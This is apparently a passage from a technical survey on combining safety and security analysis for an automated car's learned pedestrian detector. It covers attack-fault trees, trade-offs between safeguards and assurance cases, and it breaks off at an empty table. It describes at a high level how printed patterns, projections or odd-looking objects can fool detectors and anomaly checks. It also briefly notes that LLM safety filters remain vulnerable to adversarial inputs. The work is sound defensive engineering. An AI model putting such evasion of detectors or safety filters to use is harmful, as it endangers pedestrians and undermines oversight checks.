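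Engineers can avoid estimating the attack rate by calculating the risk given that an attack takes place. For the redesigned car, this is q, or 30 percent. The manufacturer can use q to compare two detectors, because a lower q is better at any given attack rate. But it cannot use q alone to decide whether to spend its budget on resisting printed patterns or on detecting people in snow.

That decision requires at least a bound on r. In the example with independent misses, the manufacturer only needs to know whether r is above or below the break-even value of 3.3 in a million. If the fleet recorded no attacks in 900,000 independent encounters, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the rate during that period was below this value. The example fleet could collect this evidence in nine days. However, the evidence would not bound the rate in the month after someone published a working design,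 and the records might miss attacks that look like accidents.

Analysts can also leave times and costs unknown in larger trees. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) translates the trees into a mathematical model that allows these unknowns, so an analyst can look for the values at which an attack becomes possible.

Another way to avoid assigning a rate to attacks is to model their cost to the attacker. In *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024) assigns probabilities to failures and costs to attacks, where cost can mean money, time or other resources. The result is a Pareto front, the set of strategies for which an attacker cannot get a higher chance of success without spending more.

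Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's small example has two components, and losing either one shuts down the system. An attacker can disable a component only if it has also failed by accident, which has a probability of 50 percent. Each attack costs 10 units. The attacker's options depend on whether the failures are visible beforehand:

| What the attacker knows | Strategy | Highest possible cost | Chance of shutdown |
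|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the failures | Attack one component | 10 | 50% |
| Nothing about the failures | Attack both components | 20 | 75% |
| Which components have failed | Attack one that has failed, if any | 10 | 75% |

An attacker who can see which components have failed needs only half the budget for a 75 percent chance of success. The average cost falls further, to 7.5, because the attacker spends nothing when neither component has failed. An attacker who waits for slush on the car's radar has the same advantage. Engineers could reduce it by hiding signs of a blocked sensor from people outside, or by making the car slow down as soon as it detects the blockage.

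Someone using the method still has to judge how much an attacker would be willing to spend, and copying can change the cost quickly. Designing a working T-shirt may take months and expensive equipment, but the next attacker only has to print it. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg applied the method to cyberattacks on an oil pipeline and found it considerably faster than earlier methods that model the tree as a timed system.

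A game model goes further and calculates the attacker's choice. Suppose the manufacturer can train each car's detector to resist either printed coats or printed masks, but not both. An attack works 10 percent of the time against a car trained to resist it and 30 percent of the time otherwise. If every car is trained to resist the same attack, an attacker who finds out which one it is will use the other and succeed 30 percent of the time. If half the cars are trained to resist each attack and the attacker can't tell them apart, either attack succeeds 20 percent of the time.

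Such a model helps to choose a defence against an attacker who adapts, but it requires assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows. An attacker who wants a car to hit a particular person may behave differently from one who wants to film a car failing to stop. The example gives the success rate of an attempt but not the number of attempts, so it does not supply r.

Engineers who distrust all these numbers can keep the usual qualitative feasibility ratings for attacks. Steiner and Liggesmeyer (2015) describe a tree in which failures have probabilities and attacks have ratings such as low, medium or high. A cut set that combines a blocked radar with a printed T-shirt might then be rated "one in 1,000, medium". This avoids overstating what the team knows and still shows that the attack works only when the radar is blocked. But the team cannot add "medium" to the probability of an accident,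 so it gets no total for H1.

### What tools for joint analysis have achieved

SESAME, a research project on systems of several robots, built a common model for safety and security data. Its *D4.3 Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022) defines a security violation as a type of failure and represents attack trees with the same structures as fault trees. Engineers can therefore attach an attack tree to a fault tree wherever an attack could cause a failure.

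The report applies the model to drones that spray crops. The hazardous event is spraying a person with pesticide. A ground station warns the drones when people are in the field, and each drone has a camera and a learned person detector as a fallback. The analysts gave each cause a likelihood from 1 to 5 and each effect a severity from 1 to 5, then multiplied them:

| Cause | Likelihood | Severity | Risk score |
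|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fails to recognise a person | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Attacker sends an unauthorised command | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The detector's score is the highest of any accidental failure, and the attack's score is higher still, but this ranking is doubtful. The attack's likelihood of 4 comes from a general catalogue of attack patterns, not from data on attacks against drones. If it were 3, the two scores would tie. The detector's score also overstates its danger, as SESAME acknowledges, because a miss causes harm only if the warning from the ground station has failed too.

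The analysis is still useful for finding a weak point. The first version of the drones' communication protocol had no authentication, so an attacker could send false messages about whether people were nearby. The report suggests changing the protocol or adding protection to it. The analysis is illustrative, and the project had not applied it to the real systems that inspired the example.

*Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems* (Fockel, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) describes a method without numerical scores for analysing a highway driving system. A safety engineer marks hazards and a security engineer marks threats on the same diagram of the system. Software then generates the combined tree and finds the minimal cut sets.

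The system may drive only on highways, so it has to know where it is. It estimates its position on a digital map once from satellite navigation and once from the car's sensors, including cameras, then checks whether the two agree. In the published example, the hazard is a missing or wrong path for the car, and it has two cut sets:

- An attacker falsifies the satellite data, and the sensor data are also wrong.
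- An attacker blocks the map data.

The first combines an attack with a failure, which separate safety and security analyses could easily miss. It also confirms that the agreement check works, because falsifying the satellite data alone does not cause the hazard. However, both position estimates rely on the same map, so a false map might make both wrong. The example includes an attack that blocks the map but not one that alters it, and the software can only trace threats that an engineer has marked.

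Fockel and colleagues tested the method on a simplified model with 9 components and a larger one with 19, both based on a driver-assistance system under development. The software found 6 cut sets in the simplified model and 12 in the larger one, and the whole run took less than four seconds. Experts in the field judged the results correct and complete. This is encouraging, but nobody compared the results with a separate manual analysis, so the experts could have missed the same causes that the software did.

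More recent work has extended these models. *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel to Support Safety and Security* (Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) changes SESAME's common model so that engineers can enter an attack directly as a basic event. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) uses trees that also include defences, with cases from a smart grid and aerospace.

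Grechi and colleagues analyze an automated car that brakes without cause and gets hit from behind, which corresponds to H2. Their tree uses an OR gate, so braking can be triggered by incorrect video from the front camera, malicious software loaded through a USB port, or malicious software sent over the network. The car also has cameras and a lidar that could check each other, but the researchers left this redundancy out of the tree to save space. If the car braked only when camera and lidar agreed, the tree would need an AND gate for camera errors, and their contribution to the hazard could be far smaller.

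Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues (2023) surveyed models for joint safety and security analysis and found that large case studies of how safety and security interact were still missing. None of the three examples fills this gap, because the drone and the automated car are illustrations and the highway study did not measure how often anything fails.

### How the trees represent a learned component

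All three examples treat the learned component, or the sensing function that would contain one, as a box:

| Example | How errors in perception appear | Rate or score |
|---|---|---|
| SESAME's spraying drone | One basic event, "person not recognised when present" | Likelihood of 3 out of 5 |
| Highway driving system | Wrong sensor data | None |
| Grechi and colleagues' automated car | Two basic events, a blurry camera image and a fault in the recognition system | None |

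The SESAME analysts say that the detector's miss is hard to break down further because it is a classification failure of the learned component. They considered attacks on the drone's communications but not on the detector itself, so a person wearing clothing that fools the detector would not appear in their tree as an attack.

A single basic event is adequate for a part that wears out at a steady rate, but for the car's pedestrian detector it leaves out the conditions, such as snow, that determine whether the radar will fail at the same time.

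The engineers could instead divide the detector's misses by cause, with separate events for snow, unusual poses and crafted objects. Snow would appear as a shared cause of camera and radar misses, while the crafted-object event would link to an attack tree. Each event would need its own evidence. For snow, the team could record how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian on winter drives. For crafted objects, it could measure how often an attempted attack succeeds against the whole car, but it would still have to leave the attack rate unspecified.

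## When does a safety measure weaken security, or the reverse?

A safety measure weakens security when an attacker can trigger it on purpose or learn something from it. A security measure weakens safety when it delays or blocks an action that protects people, or when it changes a component that engineers have already tested. Several common safeguards for learned components have one of these side effects. In the car with automatic emergency braking, a safeguard can also reduce one hazard while increasing the other, even without an attack.

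### Four relations between safety and security

Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, list four relations and credit them to Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou (2010), in *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP*. Each can apply to the car's pedestrian detector:

- **Conditional dependency:** one property requires the other. The detector's measured miss rate applies only to the weights that the engineers tested, so the safety evidence is worthless if someone has replaced them.
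- **Mutual reinforcement:** work on one property also improves the other. An independent check of the training labels can find both careless mistakes and sabotage.
- **Antagonism:** the two properties conflict. If the manufacturer stores an image of every pedestrian the detector missed, developers can retrain it on them, but a thief who copies the collection gets a set of ready-made ways to cause H1 (no braking for a pedestrian).
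- **Independence:** a measure for one property does not affect the other. A spare computer with an identical copy of the network keeps the car working if the main computer breaks, but a pattern that fools one copy also fools the other.

The usual example of antagonism is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. In *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) tried to model this door with 14 formal methods. They found that none had a dedicated way to represent the interaction between safety and security, or a measure for trade-offs between them.

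Engineers seem surer that safety depends on security than that security depends on safety. In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), 95 respondents generally agreed with the first claim but reached no clear consensus on the second.

Li and Hankin propose a measure of conflict between safety and security. Analysts list conditions under which the system is safe or unsafe. The safety score is the number of safe conditions that hold minus the number of unsafe conditions that hold. Analysts score security the same way. A change creates a conflict if it raises one score and lowers the other.

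This scoring is easy to automate, but it gives every condition the same weight. In the car, H1 and H2 (hard braking without cause) are both safety hazards. A change that removed H2 but introduced H1 could leave the safety score the same, even though the car would now hit pedestrians. Engineers therefore need to estimate how each measure affects each hazard, with and without an attacker.

### The emergency stop

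An automated vehicle that stops when a component fails avoids driving on with bad information, but anyone who can cause or fake the failure can choose where the vehicle stops. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, note that an attacker who sent false data to the TIGARS golf cart's planner could choose when to apply the emergency brake, and that stopping in the middle of a junction could be dangerous. They also treat frequent emergency stops as a hazard even without an attack.

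Kolb and colleagues describe the same kind of problem in buildings, where an intruder can release a safety lock by setting off the fire alarm, even though both the alarm and the lock work as designed.

The golf cart evidence comes from a hazard analysis, so it shows that the attack is plausible but not how often it would succeed. The mirror attacks on lidar are more direct evidence because they stopped a real vehicle.

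A vehicle could respond to a failure in other ways. When it cannot continue normally, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which they commonly define as a standstill. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog describes a white paper on automated vehicles that widens the definition to include a takeover by the driver and degraded operation. For example, a car that lost its camera at a junction might continue at 20 km/h using only its radar. It would clear a 20-metre junction in under four seconds and could stop within about 2 metres if the radar detected something.

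If the car continued slowly instead of stopping, an attacker would gain less from the attack, but pedestrians would be exposed to a car with one working sensor. An attacker could also force the car into this degraded mode because the car is easier to fool in it. The engineers have to test the mode against attacks too, and limit how long the car may use it.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how much an image differs from the training data. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system treats the network's output as unreliable. Engineers might set the threshold so that the detector flags 1 percent of ordinary street images, then test it on snow, unusual vehicles or scenes from another country. Such tests can show that the detector warns of many accidental errors.

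Suppose a check flags 95 percent of printed patterns that fool a pedestrian detector. That figure does not show how the check performs against an attacker who has taken it into account. An attacker with a similar system can test patterns beforehand and keep only one that passes. If the check had an independent 95 percent chance of flagging each pattern, an attacker who tried 20 would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that it misses.

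Language models provide some evidence of this gap. Qi and colleagues report that filters for unsafe inputs and outputs, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, reduce accidental harm but remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs. These filters screen for harmful content rather than unfamiliar images, so their failure rates would not apply to a car.

The closest evidence for driving comes from Nassi and colleagues' check, which compares an object with its surroundings. It largely withstood existing attacks, but those attacks were not designed to defeat such a check, and the redesigned stop-sign attacks showed how much difference designing an attack around a defense can make.

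The car's response to a warning can also give an attacker an opportunity. In SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, a high anomaly score can prevent braking for a pedestrian whom the network has detected. An attacker who wants to cause H1 can therefore make a correctly detected pedestrian look unfamiliar instead of hiding the pedestrian from the network. A pedestrian in a carnival costume could also prevent braking by accident.

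If the car slowed down after a warning instead, the costume would be less dangerous, but an attacker could use odd-looking objects to slow traffic. The security team therefore has to test whether an attacker can trigger the warning on purpose, as well as whether a crafted object can avoid it.

### Redundant sensors and models

A second network can catch accidental misses if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each network misses one pedestrian in 100 by accident, and the car brakes if either of them detects someone. If their misses are independent, adding the second network makes accidental misses 100 times rarer.

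It may help much less against a printed pattern, because patterns that fool one network often fool others. In the car-park tests, the success rate was 6.67 percent on production cars, compared with the average of 51.6 percent that the original papers reported for other research models. These figures come from separate systems, not from two networks in one car, but they suggest a wide range for how much a second network might help:

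| | First network alone | Two networks, 51.6% carry-over | Two networks, 6.67% carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental misses, if independent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Success of a pattern that fools the first network 80% of the time | 80% | 41% | 5% |

Neither carry-over rate is an upper limit, because an attacker who knows about both networks can design a pattern that works against both. Using different designs and training data for the two networks would probably make this harder. A second network identical to the first would add almost no protection, even against most accidental misses.

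The rule for combining the outputs also affects H2. If either network can trigger the brakes, someone who projects a false pedestrian needs to fool only one. If the projection has a 30 percent chance of fooling each network, and the results are independent, it has a 51 percent chance of triggering the brakes. Requiring both networks to agree would reduce that chance to 9 percent but make H1 more likely.

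A different type of sensor is usually a better check than another network that uses the same camera image. But Hallyburton and colleagues' attack on camera and lidar shows that different sensors can also fail together, so engineers have to test them as a pair.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as Bunzel's comparison showed. The lower accuracy would affect pedestrians in every encounter, whereas the training would help them only during an attack.

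Suppose adversarial training raises the accidental miss rate from 10 to 12 in 10,000 encounters and lowers an attack's success rate from 60 to 20 percent. If fewer than one encounter in 2,000 involves an attack, the training causes more cases of H1 than it prevents. For a fleet with 100,000 encounters a day, that threshold is 50 attacks a day.

The calculation also assumes that the attack is of the kind used in training. A network trained to resist small changes in pixel values may do no better against a printed coat than one without that training. The manufacturer would then lose accuracy and gain nothing, however often attacks occur.

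The developers could instead keep an ordinary network and add an adversarially trained one as a second check. Detecting pedestrians in fog would then not depend only on the network that handles fog badly, but the added network could cause needless braking.

### Security updates and old safety evidence

When someone publishes a way to attack a car, the security team wants to fix the weakness within days. The safety team may have spent months testing the current version, and those results may not apply to the fixed one. This is clearest when the fix is a retrained network. Suppose the old network missed 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test and the new one misses 95. The total is slightly lower, but the 95 may include 40 people whom the old network detected, and all 40 could be wheelchair users.

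An update can also cause harm without affecting the network. Li and Hankin illustrate this with a hypothetical pipeline in which a control centre shuts off a pump and a valve when the pressure is abnormal. If an attacker jams the connections to the control centre, a local backup can still shut them off. In their final scenario, a security patch accidentally blocks the backup as well, removing a safeguard that engineers rely on during an attack. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

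Security checks can also take too long. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber‐physical systems* that authentication, which confirms who is sending a command, can compromise safety by delaying access to a safety-critical function. If authenticating the camera's images added 50 milliseconds to each braking decision, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel another 0.7 metres before it began to brake. The engineers could reduce the delay by having the camera and computer exchange cryptographic keys when the car starts, so that each image needs only a short check.

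Waiting for complete test results can also cause harm. In this invented example, attackers use a published weakness to cause H1 three times a day across the fleet. A full set of safety tests takes 14 days. The patch has a 5 percent chance of containing a mistake, which would cause 100 cases of H1 a day for two days before the manufacturer could withdraw the patch.

| Choice | Expected cases of H1 | Main danger |
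|---|---|---|
| Test for 14 days, then release | 42 | Attacks continue during the tests |
| Release to every car at once | 10 | A faulty patch causes 200 cases |
| Release to 1% of cars for two days, then to all if no case appears | About 7 | The small trial misses the mistake |

The trial has a lower expected number of cases, but it is not a reliable safety test. A faulty patch would cause about two cases on average during the trial, with a 14 percent chance of causing none. If it caused none, the manufacturer would release it to every car.

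The best choice depends on what the patch changes. If it only replaces the program that downloads maps, the evidence for the detector still applies, as long as images reach the detector unaltered and on time. Engineers have to check both conditions, because even a change in image compression can make a network much less accurate. If the patch changes the detector's weights, they need to repeat the detector tests and compare the errors for each group of pedestrians. In the meantime, the manufacturer could lower the car's top speed.

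### Settling a conflict over the plausibility check

Suppose the manufacturer adds a plausibility check to the car's two-sensor design. After the radar confirms an object, a program scores how believable the network's detection is. The score depends on whether the figure has a realistic size at that distance, stands on the ground and moves naturally from one image to the next. The car brakes only if the score exceeds a threshold.

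Raising the threshold makes the check reject more pictures of pedestrians on walls, so H2 becomes rarer. The check also rejects more real people, such as someone crouching or carrying a large board, so H1 becomes more common. An attacker may also find it easier to cause H1, because strange clothing can lower the score even if the network still detects the wearer.

Few methods help teams resolve conflicts between safety and security requirements. Sun and colleagues found only limited work on identifying and resolving these conflicts in industrial systems, and some methods presented as helping are not dedicated to the task. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* uses a joint probability model to make a decision in a simple case where the requirements conflict.

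Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, describe an arrangement in which safety and security specialists work separately but meet at planned synchronisation points. There they exchange information and decide on trade-offs. For the plausibility check, the safety team could bring error counts from ordinary driving and the security team could bring the results of staged attacks. These invented counts show what the combined table might look like:

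| Setting | H1 by accident, per month | H2 by accident, per month | H1 in 100 attempts to hide a pedestrian | H2 in 100 attempts to provoke braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 600 | 30 | 40 |
| Medium | 12 | 200 | 34 | 10 |
| Strict | 20 | 100 | 44 | 4 |

Without an attacker, the medium setting is the best of the three if half of the H1 cases and one in 50 of the accidental H2 cases cause a serious injury. It then leads to 10 serious injuries a month, compared with 12 for strict and 17 for lenient. The strict setting causes the fewest accidental errors in total, 120 a month compared with 212 for medium, but more of them are H1, which is usually more harmful than H2.

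An attacker who wants to provoke braking can wait until a lorry is close behind the car, so suppose that half of the provoked stops cause a serious injury. Compared with the medium setting, the strict setting then prevents three injuries in every 100 attempts, but it adds two accidental injuries a month. If nobody tries to hide a pedestrian, the strict setting is the better choice when attackers try to provoke braking more than about 67 times a month.

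Attempts to hide pedestrians, by contrast, favor the less strict setting. If half of the successful attempts cause a serious injury, the strict setting adds five injuries per 100 attempts. With 20 such attempts a month, the break-even point rises from 67 to 100 attempts to provoke braking. The presence of an attacker is therefore not enough reason to make the check stricter, because the better setting depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

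Neither team should set the threshold alone, because each is responsible for only part of the table. The decision should belong to a named person who is accountable for the whole car's safety and has the authority to delay its release. A developer who only minimised the number of errors would choose the strict setting without noticing that it causes more injuries.

The person who decides also has to judge how to weigh injuries to people in the car against injuries to pedestrians, who did not choose to use it, and test results can't settle that. She should ask who the eight additional victims of accidental H1 would be under the strict setting. If most were wheelchair users whose outlines the check flagged as implausible, she could reasonably reject that setting even if it had the lowest total.

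If she chooses medium, the record should include the assumption that attempts to provoke braking stay below the break-even point. It should also include a threshold below that point for reopening the decision, perhaps 30 suspected attacks a month, because some attacks will look like accidents. Such reviews may be uncommon. Respondents in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* agreed that safety and security practitioners rarely interact during requirements engineering and system assurance.

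The teams can also look for a design that reduces the conflict. Menon and Vidalis base their approach to resolving conflicts on defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. Instead of ignoring a doubtful detection, the car could brake gently for half a second while it collects ten more images, then brake hard if the score improves.

Even after half a second of gentle braking, the car would have ample room to stop from 50 km/h for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. If a child stepped out 15 metres ahead, immediate hard braking would stop the car about a metre short, but with the half-second delay it would hit the child at about 25 km/h. The engineers could therefore allow the delay only when the radar shows enough distance, and make the car brake hard at once for anything closer. An attacker could still provoke a hard stop with a false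 pedestrian at close range, so the accountable person would have to accept that risk or require another safeguard.

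## Should the two analyses be merged, and what do standards require?

Researchers broadly agree that safety and security engineers have to exchange results, but they disagree about whether one analysis should contain the other. No published trial appears to have compared a merged process with a coordinated one, so the dispute rests mostly on argument and experience. Standards don't settle it either, because most cover only safety or only security, or just call for the two teams to communicate.

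### Treating a threat as a kind of hazard

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that safety frameworks can often include threat models. Like Qi and colleagues, she distinguishes harm caused by a system from harm done to it. Safety is therefore the better starting point for anyone who mainly wants to know whether a learned component will hurt people. Since a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one, security engineers can do their threat modelling within the safety assessment and add their findings to it.

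For the car with automatic emergency braking, the team would start from H1 (no braking for a pedestrian) and list both fog and the printed T-shirt as causes, rather than start by scoring the network's weaknesses. Khlaaf criticises AI developers who borrow security scores such as DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, because these rate individual vulnerabilities instead of the whole design and because other researchers have found them subjective. The manufacturer could not determine whether the car still brakes from a high score for the network's sensitivity to a pattern.

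She is equally critical of some safety methods. Engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis and fault trees for hardware, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic: they have a definite cause and recur whenever the same conditions do. She also doubts that stricter development can help a network as much as it helps ordinary software, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

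Khlaaf instead recommends system-level frameworks such as MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard, with a separate operational design domain for each application. Her version of the domain includes routes of attack, such as sensors and training data, and assets, such as data and computing power. A safety engineer who filled it in for the car would have to consider the camera as a route of attack.

This arrangement still leaves the attack rate unknown. Khlaaf's risk index multiplies the probability of a hazardous condition by its severity, and she leaves the estimation of that probability to later work. Listing the T-shirt as a cause of H1 in a safety framework doesn't supply that probability. The framework also has no natural place for losses that hurt nobody on the road, such as the theft of street footage. Khlaaf's claim allows for this, since she limits it to cases where safety and harm are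 the main concerns.

### Testing a safety argument against attacks

Supporters of security-informed safety make a narrower proposal, in which engineers keep the safety argument and ask how an attack could undermine each part of it. Bloomfield and other supporters use the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), explains that the slogan means a security problem can defeat a safety argument, not that safety and security are the same property.

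In Zhao's example, the safety argument for an automated car includes the claim that every identified hazard has a countermeasure. An attacker bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes the perception threshold. The list of hazards may still be complete, but the countermeasures no longer work as they did when the engineers tested them.

The effect could be large even if the attacker doesn't change the network's weights. Suppose the car accepts a detection when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold of 60 percent, and misses 1 percent of pedestrians at that threshold. If the network detects another 8 percent of pedestrians with confidence between 60 and 95 percent, an attacker who raises the threshold to 95 percent increases the miss rate to 9 percent.

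Under this approach, the safety team needs only the security results that affect its claims, while the security team still handles theft and privacy. *Security Informed Safety*, guidance from the British protective security agency NPSA, includes worked examples and guides to building the arguments. The approach works only if somebody challenges each claim, and a safety engineer who has never seen an attack on an update system may not think to ask about the signature check.

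### Why some researchers defend the distinction

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates the need for different methods with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from it. Bob repeats the calculation and compares the results. Eve can get past this check by altering the message and calculating a new checksum. To prevent that, Alice needs a message authentication code, which is calculated from both the message and a secret key that Eve lacks.

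The same choice arises on the link between the car's camera and its computer. A 32-bit checksum would miss about one in 4.3 billion random corruptions, but it would never detect an attacker who changes the image and recalculates the checksum. An authentication code would detect both, so one tool can sometimes serve both safety and security. Neither would help against the printed T-shirt, because the camera records the pattern correctly and the image arrives unaltered.

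The paper argues that clear boundaries help researchers choose methods and funders decide where money should go. Its proposals include designing for safety and security together from the start, responding jointly to incidents and monitoring for both kinds of problem, so it is not arguing for isolated teams.

Zhao wants to keep the concepts of safety and security apart because Chinese uses the word *anquan* for both. If a review document calls the altered threshold only an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask whether the hazard analysis is complete and never request evidence about update signatures. He proposes a separate word for security and argues that engineers must distinguish the two properties before they can study how one affects the other.

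These are good reasons to keep separate terms and evidence, but weaker reasons to have separate teams, since one team could record accidental and deliberate causes under different labels.

### Separate work with planned exchanges

A merged process changes the methods themselves. According to Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach*, part of an automotive handbook, a unified approach would extend HARA, the automotive procedure for analysing hazards, to hazards caused by malicious events. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, reject both a unified approach and complete separation. They want each team to keep its own methods and exchange specified information at planned synchronisation points, the arrangement that Gleirscher and colleagues described for industrial robots.

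Their objections to merging are largely practical:

- Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams and short of skilled staff, so they can't attend every joint workshop.
- Specialists may overestimate how well they understand the other field and make confident decisions about it.
- A single score for both kinds of risk discards information about uncertainty.
- Several major security patches may come out in less time than a joint analysis takes.

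Safety and security also conflict over openness. A safety certificate depends on an argument that outsiders can inspect, but an attacker can use the same argument to find the system's weaknesses. Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) therefore includes steps to restrict what the teams share. For the car, the security team could report that a printed pattern prevents braking in 30 percent of attempts, without sharing the pattern itself.

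SSAF gives both teams a common structure for their claims and links their records. If the security team changes the entry for a vulnerability, the change carries over to every linked hazard. The carmaker might schedule exchanges between the teams after they have listed their causes, before they set the plausibility threshold, and before each software release.

The links are also the weak point, because a new finding about printed patterns will not reach the safety team if nobody has connected the network's sensitivity to them with H1. People in a joint workshop might notice the connection by accident. Johnson and Kelly's paper describes the framework and its expected benefits but does not test it. In a later thesis, Johnson (2021) adds an explicit argument about risks that arise from interactions, and a separate argument about whether the organisation's people and procedures justify confidence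 in the result.

### Has anyone compared the processes?

The closest thing to a cost comparison is a simulation in *Will safety-security co-engineering pay off?* (2021), which applied a cost model to two industrial cases, one in space technology and one in medical devices. In the simulation, adopting any of the selected joint practices improved quality in both cases, but costs rose in one and fell in the other. The researchers warn that the results do not generalise and present the cost model as their main contribution.

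*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* applied three joint methods to the same vessel. FMVEA, which examines a system component by component, found single failures such as a lost communication link. CHASSIS, which starts from how people use a system, found mistakes in the order of operations, such as an operator starting work before completing the safety and security procedures. STPA with STPA-Sec found problems in the interactions between components. The researchers found it hard to compare the effort each method required because the methods need such different inputs. Since each method found different hazards, the choice of method may matter as much as the choice between merged and separate teams.

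Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) had a contractor build a single tool covering safety, security and human factors, and try it on software for tracking drone deliveries. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) reports that the contractor took about a week to write 23 safety and human-factors requirements, eight security requirements and some more general ones. Dstl then checked the document against considerations it had chosen in advance. The document covered 100 percent of the considerations for organisation, 69 percent for equipment, 50 percent for training and none for military doctrine.

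Many of the requirements, such as one for detecting false satellite signals, concerned the drone rather than the tracking software. Some also seemed to go unnoticed because several people were adding to the tool at once. Putting both analyses in one tool therefore doesn't ensure that each specialist reads the other's entries. The exercise had no comparison group, so the gaps might have been just as large with separate analyses.

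A proper trial would give many teams the same system, assign them at random to a merged or a coordinated process, and count how many planted causes each team found. This would be expensive. If the number of causes found had a standard deviation of three across teams, and the better process found two more on average, the trial would need about 35 teams for each process to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

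For the car, the planned exchanges look like the better choice for now. Accidents and attacks require different kinds of evidence, and the exchanges preserve both. The manufacturer can add joint workshops for questions that neither team can answer alone. This judgement is based on arguments, and a trial could overturn it.

### An assurance case for H1

An assurance case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use. It consists of claims, the reasoning that connects them and the evidence for each. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

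For H1, the case could look like this, with invented limits:

- **Top claim:** on dry town streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the current software makes H1 acceptably rare in ordinary use and hard to cause on purpose.
  - **Accidents:** the car fails to brake for at most one pedestrian in 1,000.
    - Evidence: 3,000 representative encounters without a failure, and separate tests for children, wheelchair users and people in unusual poses.
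  - **Attacks:** an attacker at the roadside who can study a similar detector succeeds in at most 5 percent of attempts, and nobody can replace the weights or camera images unnoticed.
    - Evidence: staged attacks on the whole car by testers who know its defences, and attempts to break into its software.
  - **Interaction:** the measures behind each of these claims do not undermine the other.
    - Evidence: proof that every car runs the weights that the safety team tested, braking tests that include the delay from security checks, and attempts to block braking by triggering the plausibility check.

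The engineers don't know how often attacks will occur, so they can't combine the accidental miss rate and the attack's success rate into one figure. The top claim therefore has a separate limit for each.

A reviewer who looks for defeaters will see why separate tests are needed. If wheelchair users make up 0.2 percent of pedestrians, the 3,000 encounters will include about six of them. Detecting all six would still be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 40 percent for that group.

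Sixty independent attack attempts without a success would likewise support the 5 percent figure only for attackers who are no better than the testers. The record should therefore include how long the testers worked, what equipment they had and what they knew about the car.

Without the interaction claim, each team could be right about its own part and the car could still be dangerous. For example, the safety team might have tested the old weights while the security team tested the new ones. Doubt also adds up across the three claims. If each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15 percent.

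Some researchers want software to help keep the safety and security claims connected. A white paper from fortiss, a German research institute, shows how to translate a safety argument automatically into a tree of attacks and defences. The results of the security analysis then raise or lower confidence in the safety argument. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, uses SSAF to structure a joint case and notes that little guidance existed on how to structure one.

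### Which changes reopen the case

An assurance case applies to one version of the car in one set of conditions. Three kinds of change reopen the example:

| Change | Accident claim | Attack claim | Interaction claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a new attack | Stands unless the attack uses something people ordinarily wear or carry, or the fix alters the car | Try the attack on the whole car | Check what the proposed fix would change |
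| The developers retrain the network | Repeat the tests for each group of pedestrians | Search again for patterns that fool it | Check thresholds that engineers set for the old network |
| The manufacturer widens the operational design domain | Test the new conditions | Repeat the attacks in the new conditions | Check that safeguards still act in time |

A published attack can invalidate the attack claim before anyone uses the attack on a road. If testers reproduce the attack and it works in 30 percent of attempts, the claimed limit of 5 percent no longer holds, and the manufacturer has to fix the car, restrict its use or withdraw the claim. The accident claim usually still holds, unless the attack relies on an ordinary product, such as a coat that shops already sell.

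One decision can affect all three claims. For example, raising the design domain's speed limit from 50 to 70 km/h increases the car's stopping distance from about 14 metres to 27. If the network first detects a pedestrian at 40 metres, the car receives about 13 images before it has to brake, instead of 37. An accidental gap in detection becomes more dangerous, an attacker has to fool the network on fewer images, and a plausibility check that waits for ten images uses up most of the available time.

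BSI (2025), a guide from the British standards body on combining functional safety and cyber security, recommends recording the assumptions behind a system and using them to reassess the earlier assurance case after an upgrade. This would help a manufacturer avoid repeating every test after a small update, such as one to a map program.

### What the standards ask for

Companies generally follow standards by choice unless a law or contract obliges them to. A company must meet a standard's requirements to claim that it follows the standard, but it can choose other solutions where the standard only makes a recommendation. Technical reports usually only provide information.

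| Document | Status in 2026 | Subject | Position on joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
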